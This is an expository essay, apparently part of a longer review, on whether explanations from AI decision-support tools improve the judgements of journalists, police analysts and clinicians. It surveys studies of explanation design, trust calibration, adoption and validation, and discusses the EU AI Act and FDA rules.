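There is little controlled evidence on journalists' decisions. Warren and colleagues note that researchers have tested explanations for automated fact-checking almost only on lay people. In one experiment they cite that did include journalists, written explanations from a disinformation detector helped lay people identify false information but did not improve journalists' performance. Perhaps the explanations told journalists nothing they wouldn't have noticed themselves, as seems to have happened with the police officers who read that robbers use motorways. The journalists may also have ignored the explanations because they noticed weaknesses in them.

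Explanations don't reliably help lay people either. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, neither feature attributions nor examples changed how true people thought a news story was, but both made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Recruitment is one obstacle to better experiments. In May 2024 there were only 439 independent fact-checking projects in the world. When Warren and colleagues advertised their study, they received more than 200 spurious replies and 31 genuine ones, which led to ten interviews. An experiment with several groups would need many times as many participants.

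Journalists also rarely decide alone. One interviewee's organisation publishes a fact-check only when the whole team agrees, and an American journalist rechecked one story about seven times as its drafts changed. An experiment on individuals could exaggerate the harm from a wrong AI output, because in a newsroom a colleague might catch the error. It could also understate the harm if the whole team would see the same score and treat it as independent support for each other's judgement.

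Researchers have also proposed a human-first rule, under which fact-checkers make their own judgement before consulting the AI. Most journalists in the deepfake role-play already chose to work in roughly this order, so the study can't show whether a rule would improve their decisions. Experiments in other fields give mixed results, and lay participants who answered first often gave up good answers once they saw the AI's.

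Researchers could turn the role-play into a test of the rule by randomly assigning some journalists to write down a verdict and their reasons before seeing the detector's score, while the others see the score immediately. Some of the scores would have to be wrong. The written reasons would show whether a journalist who changed her mind had found a flaw in her own evidence or had only reacted to the score. An editor could also read them before deciding whether to publish.

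## Why explanations often fail to meet users' needs

Fact-checkers want to know which sources a tool searched, and the analysts who read burglary forecasts in North Rhine-Westphalia wanted reasons in police terms. Software developers often design the explanations, but they have usually never worked as fact-checkers or police analysts. A developer can produce a heatmap or a list of feature scores with ready-made software, but she still has to find out what a nurse needs to know before sending a patient to a specialist.

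### What 194 developers designed

Laws and company policies increasingly require explanations, which assumes that developers can write them. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this assumption in two experiments with 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Of the class, 63% had work, internship or research experience in data science. The students had been taught about explaining AI in lectures and a lab session, but not about eye disease or how to write for patients.

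The students had to explain an imaginary low-cost device that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4, using a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and people's homes. Each student received a trained model and had about eight hours to write a general guide to the system (a global explanation) and an explanation of one patient's result (a local explanation).

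In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 students to six versions of a policy. The three short versions required, in a single sentence, plain-language documentation, the name of whoever was responsible for the system, and clear explanations of its results. The three long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14). At each length, one version gave effective collaboration between people and AI as its purpose, one gave the dignity of individuals, and one gave no purpose.

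The policy's wording made little difference. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and rarely named the responsible organisation, although even the short version required this. Many claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't.

In the second experiment, another 70 students all received the long list, and compliance counted towards their grade. They met more of the requirements than the first group, but only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated which personal data the system had used. The researchers also told these students who their readers would be, whereas the first group had to decide for themselves, so grading may not explain all of the improvement.

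An explanation can comply with a policy and still be useless, so Nahar and colleagues also looked for four problems that would make it hard to use.

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert couldn't interpret it | 7% of local and 12% of global explanations | A list of numbers for the top row of pixels |
| The reader needs to know machine learning | 88% of all solutions | "Confusion matrix" in a guide for nurses |
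| A patient would need medical knowledge | 22% of local explanations | "Neovascularization" with no definition |
| It ignores how people would use the device | 66% of solutions | Accuracy by age group, with no advice to take care with the groups where it is low |

Grading significantly reduced only the last problem, especially in the general guides. In the first experiment, 98% of the local explanations highlighted part of the eye image, usually with a method the students had learned in class. Almost half of the local explanations did not describe what the highlighted areas meant.

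The researchers made these judgements themselves. They had interviewed clinicians, regulators and patients beforehand, and two raters agreed closely on a sample of 40 solutions, but the researchers did not test the explanations on nurses or patients. The students also had no clinician to ask, whereas developers in a company might.

Only four local explanations passed the automatic test for plain language, which was probably too strict. The test uses a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, so it penalises medical names. One handout that the researchers praised tells the patient that the scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, that this can lead to blindness, and that they should urgently see a specialist. The standard formula puts its three-sentence summary at about eleventh-grade level, or about eighth-grade level without the name of the disease, but a patient could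 understand what to do in either case.

In their reflections, almost all the students said it was hard to write plainly. They rarely mentioned how hard it was to know what a nurse or patient would want explained, which was arguably the bigger problem. Nahar and colleagues suggest that developers test their explanations on a user, or at least on a chatbot playing the role of one. The chatbot seems a poor substitute, because it can process technical terms such as "confusion matrix" and may not flag them as unfamiliar to a nurse.

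### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often ask for information about the whole system rather than about a single result. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them feature scores, counterfactuals and a model made of short rules. The clinicians stressed that they wanted background on the model as well as its predictions and explanations. Some of their remarks suggested that feature scores can be hard to believe because they are so simple. They also worried about being responsible for a decision even if they trusted the AI enough to follow it, and no explanation of the output can remove that worry.

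Röber and colleagues describe a similar finding by Cai and colleagues (2019), who studied pathologists working with AI on prostate cancer. Besides the AI's accuracy, the pathologists wanted to know what data it had learned from and how readily it called something cancer.

In a hypothetical example, two systems each examine 1,000 tissue samples, 200 of which contain cancer. Both are right 90% of the time.

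| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 10 | 90 |
| Healthy samples flagged as cancer | 90 | 10 |
| Cancer results that are right | 190 of 280 (68%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Healthy results that are right | 710 of 720 (99%) | 790 of 880 (90%) |

If a pathologist knows that system A tends to report cancer where there is none and that system B tends to miss it, she should take a second look when A reports cancer and when B reports none. She couldn't learn which results to recheck from the accuracy figure or a heatmap of one sample.

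Nahar and colleagues used Cai and colleagues' study in their course to teach students that different people need different information, but most of the students' guides still read like notes for other developers. A student who reports a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong results of each kind, gives the pathologist the numbers she needs but leaves her to work out which results to double-check.

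Other clinicians wanted different things. Röber and colleagues cite interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) with ten clinicians, who valued feature scores because they draw attention to relevant facts about the patient. The clinicians found similar past cases less helpful, since patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. They also wanted a measure of certainty with each prediction. In a study by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), practitioners wanted to know how recent the model was and how to read its explanations, but worried that the tool would add to their work.

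Professionals' preference for an explanation doesn't show that it would improve their decisions. The clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study preferred feature scores to similar cases, but in the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, similar cases had the better record, though the evidence was thin. In one of those studies, clinicians liked feature scores best but agreed with the AI equally often whichever explanation they saw. People may be bad at predicting what will help them, particularly with a tool they have never used. Röber and colleagues' interviewees said their work involved very little AI decision support.

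Clinicians may also want an explanation for reasons other than catching errors, such as having something to tell the patient or to write in the record in case a colleague questions the decision. These are good reasons to provide one, but a study of diagnostic accuracy could find no benefit even if the explanation met these needs perfectly. To test whether it also improves decisions, researchers would have to give a random half of the clinicians the explanation they asked for and compare how many right and wrong AI suggestions each half accepted.

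### What evaluations leave out

Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI. Almost 60% of the articles included no evaluation, and only 8% had experts in the field assess the explanations qualitatively.

Studies of clinicians are better, but they often don't measure what matters most, whether clinicians' trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the AI's competence. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 healthcare studies, of which 57 measured trust and 11 reported that it was calibrated. But only six of the 57 used a measure designed to show calibration, so at least five of the 11 must have based that finding on something else, such as higher accuracy, which can rise even if people follow the AI indiscriminately.

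Most of the other 46 studies lacked the data to tell whether clinicians' trust was well calibrated, so as a group they don't show that it was badly calibrated. In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust or confidence, or were more willing to use the system, but this is an improvement only if the system was reliable enough to justify it.

About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, but what counted as positive ranged from fewer missed fractures to users finding the tool acceptable. Strong and colleagues found only four studies of treatment decisions that measured patients' outcomes in real care. Many studies also did not count the extra work that AI creates, such as checking drafts, dealing with false alarms and explaining the system to colleagues. This work can cancel out the time a tool saves, for example when a radiologist has to document why she disagreed with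 it.

Explainability was the safety measure researchers proposed most often, with 24 studies recommending it. Only six recommended monitoring the system's performance after its introduction. A hospital that adopted explainability without monitoring could have no way to notice that its AI had become less accurate.

### Causes outside the interface

Some professionals don't use an AI tool for reasons that no display could change. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance on a tool from adoption, which is whether someone regularly chooses to consult it. The study drew on 16 interviews in the United States, covering medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. It identified four influences on adoption: the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them, and the consequences for others, such as patients or clients.

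Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used tools that search and organise documents to find relevant material. Clinicians have a similar need because they have to read long patient histories, but according to the medical interviewees, they seldom used these tools. Explaining how the tools select documents wouldn't remove the main obstacles the interviewees described: clinicians' confidence in their own expertise, doubts about whether anyone had shown the tools to be safe, and uncertainty about who would be liable for a mistake. One interviewee objected to being told what to do by a system that would not take over the liability.

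Several interviewees also said that tools fitted badly into existing work, and one pointed out that any extra effort can be too much in jobs where burnout is common. Interviewees were more willing to use AI for administrative tasks, where mistakes do less harm and the time saved is obvious.

Part of the difficulty is that most decision tools give a single recommendation and can't answer follow-up questions. A lawyer contrasted a computer's score for the risk of reoffending with testimony from a probation officer, whom a defence lawyer could cross-examine. A physician noted that clinicians are used to discussing advice with the colleagues who give it. Some interviewees liked that a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but its reply may be a new justification rather than an account of how it reached its first answer.

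The evidence is suggestive at best. Only two interviewees came from law and four from journalism, and several were researchers who worked with practitioners rather than practitioners themselves. People also can't always say why they avoid a tool. But the interviews support the view in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that explanations are one of several influences on whether police officers rely on AI appropriately. If a physician ignores a tool because she fears a lawsuit, a better heatmap won't address that fear.

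### Relying on tests of the system

One response to poor explanations is to stop depending on them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explanations for clinical use and instead recommend rigorous validation, which means testing the system on data from both where it was developed and elsewhere. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* takes a similar view. Many approved medical devices use models that nobody can interpret directly, so requiring explanations would in practice mean adding them after the fact.

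The best argument from critics of heatmaps is that a hospital can measure whether an AI system finds more tumours but has no good way to tell whether a heatmap accurately shows what the model relied on. Zocholl and colleagues at Europol applied four methods to the same model's output for the same image and got four clearly different heatmaps. They report that there is no theoretical solution in sight, and that practitioners sometimes choose a method by personal preference. If a physician's confidence in a diagnosis would change with the developer's choice of method, the heatmap gives neither of them good evidence. Medicine also accepts some drugs without a full account of how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

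Validation shows how accurate a system is on average, so a physician who knows that it is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether it is wrong about today's patient. Explanations address this limitation only if they help her find out, and the heatmaps in the earlier experiments mostly didn't.

A stronger objection is that the test data can have the same flaw as the training data. Zocholl and colleagues give the example of a deepfake detector that learns to recognise fakes by image size and format, because the fakes in its training set happened to differ from the real images in both. If the test images come from the same collection, the detector will pass. Testing it on images from elsewhere would show that it fails, but not why. An explanation could give the developer a clue, although a heatmap might not, since a file's format isn't visible in any part of the picture.

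Developers can use such clues better than physicians can. They can try several explanation methods, form a suspicion, change the training data and see whether the error disappears. Ghassemi and colleagues are concerned with a physician who has one patient, one heatmap and no means of checking it. Explanations could therefore be useful to developers even if they don't help physicians at the bedside.

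### Showing evidence for and against

Another response is to have the AI set out the evidence for and against the options a person is considering, rather than recommend an answer. The person then draws the conclusion. Tim Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI".

In the invented case of the man with a torn aorta, the display would show the physician that his severe pain and raised troponin fit a heart attack, but that the difference in blood pressure between his arms points to a tear. She would have no recommendation to anchor on, and the display would be useful even if she already suspected the right diagnosis. In related advice for the police, Zocholl and colleagues suggest keeping people engaged by giving them several pieces of an explanation to put together themselves.

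The direct evidence from clinicians is limited. Cabitza and colleagues improved accuracy by displaying arguments for and against a diagnosis, but only ten clinicians took part. The format also differs from Miller's proposal if it still steers people towards an answer.

Displaying the evidence for each diagnosis may not help clinicians choose between them. Weighing evidence takes time, and clinicians at Penda's busy clinics in Nairobi had switched from the full consultation to a one-paragraph summary. The AI also selects which evidence to show. If it wrongly recorded the man's blood pressure as equal in both arms, the display would lack the most important clue but look just as balanced. Even when the evidence is complete, someone who counts the items instead of weighing them could diagnose a heart attack because more items fit it.

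The most serious drawback of showing evidence without a recommendation may be the loss of good advice. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment on skin lesions, raters became much more accurate when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, but not when they saw similar images and had to draw their own conclusion. If a system is right more often than its users, withholding its answer will lead to some mistakes that a recommendation would have prevented. Showing only evidence makes more sense where users have information the system lacks, or where several options are defensible, as in the treatment of sepsis.

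### Building accountability into the organisation

The two responses so far concern one person using one system. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue in *Holding AI to Account* that this leaves out the colleagues to whom a clinician must justify her decisions. Their argument draws on their own observations of breast cancer screening and of the meetings in which radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and nurses plan a patient's treatment. If an AI system has influenced a diagnosis, the radiologist must also explain its output to the others. A heatmap that satisfied her at her desk may be little help if a surgeon asks why she dismissed the AI's warning.

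Procter and colleagues observed radiologists using a tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, with many false alarms. The radiologists made sense of the tool partly by remembering how it had behaved on earlier cases. The researchers propose replacing memory with a "system biography", a searchable record of the AI's past outputs, what clinicians did with them, and the correct diagnosis once it was known.

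Suppose an AI is right 92% of the time overall, and it reports no cancer in a patient with unusually dense tissue near the chest wall. The radiologist searches for similar cases and finds 40. The AI was right in 24 of them, or 60%, which gives her a good reason to look again, and her colleagues can check that reason. If she found only five similar cases, the percentage would mean very little, but the small number would warn her that the AI had rarely been used on such patients.

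Procter and colleagues argue that even a system that was nearly always right would need all this. Its accuracy can differ between kinds of tumour and between hospitals, and can change over time, which would be hard to detect without such a record. They also point out that expert radiologists have to account for their decisions, so an AI of equal skill should have to as well.

The proposed system biography has weaknesses. A hospital usually learns the truth sooner about patients it sends for a biopsy than about those it sends home, so the record will contain the AI's false alarms long before it contains the cancers the AI missed. Until those cancers are added, the record will make the AI look better at ruling out cancer than it is. Keeping the record also takes staff time, and Procter and colleagues accept that this could cancel some of the savings from AI. They observed the screening when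 hospitals still used film, and they drew the idea of a system biography from that fieldwork but did not test it.

A record of the system's outputs and the correct diagnoses would still give Ghassemi and colleagues much of what they want, because it is a form of continuous validation. It would also show clinicians how the system has performed on patients like the one in front of them, which a published accuracy figure can't do.

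### What the rules ask for

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with explanations. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) reports that article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Zocholl and colleagues write that article 14 requires that a person overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, for example with the available interpretation tools, and that article 86 lets someone affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its main elements so that they can challenge it.

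Most of this isn't yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in policing, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little practical effect before then.

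None of the three articles specifies a type of explanation. Requiring a particular type, such as heatmaps, would be a mistake, but without more detail developers have to interpret the law themselves, much as the students interpreted their policy. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* concludes that different areas of law need different kinds of explanation, and that current methods don't fully meet the needs of any of them. The main shortcomings are that the explanations don't reflect the model faithfully enough or convey its confidence well enough.

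In the United States, explanations can help decide whether software counts as a medical device. The law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies in its guidance on clinical decision support, exempts some software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the students' retinopathy device would be regulated however well they explained it. The condition is awkward to apply to a language model, because the reasons it gives may let a clinician check the recommendation even if the model didn't use those reasons to produce it.

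Strong and colleagues point to a separate set of FDA transparency principles, one of which concerns how well the human and the AI perform together. This is closer to what patients need, since they benefit from an explanation only if it leads to a better decision.

Zocholl and colleagues list 11 qualities of a good explanation for the police, some of which conflict. An explanation should be simple but accurate, and it should select what matters but also include all relevant information. An officer deciding whether to search a house would resolve these conflicts differently from the person who lives there, and the researchers accept that the two may need different explanations of the same output. They also warn that convincing explanations can encourage people to accept wrong results, but argue that the police would run a greater risk by not using explanations.

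Using an AI system with no explanation and no other safeguard is probably riskier than using one with an explanation, but a police force could also test the system regularly, record its mistakes and require a second piece of evidence before anyone acts on its output. Human involvement in name only would not be enough. Zocholl and colleagues cite a European Court of Justice ruling (C-634/21) under which a decision can legally count as automated if the person's contribution is minimal. So an officer who reads an explanation and approves every result may not satisfy the law, however good the explanation is.
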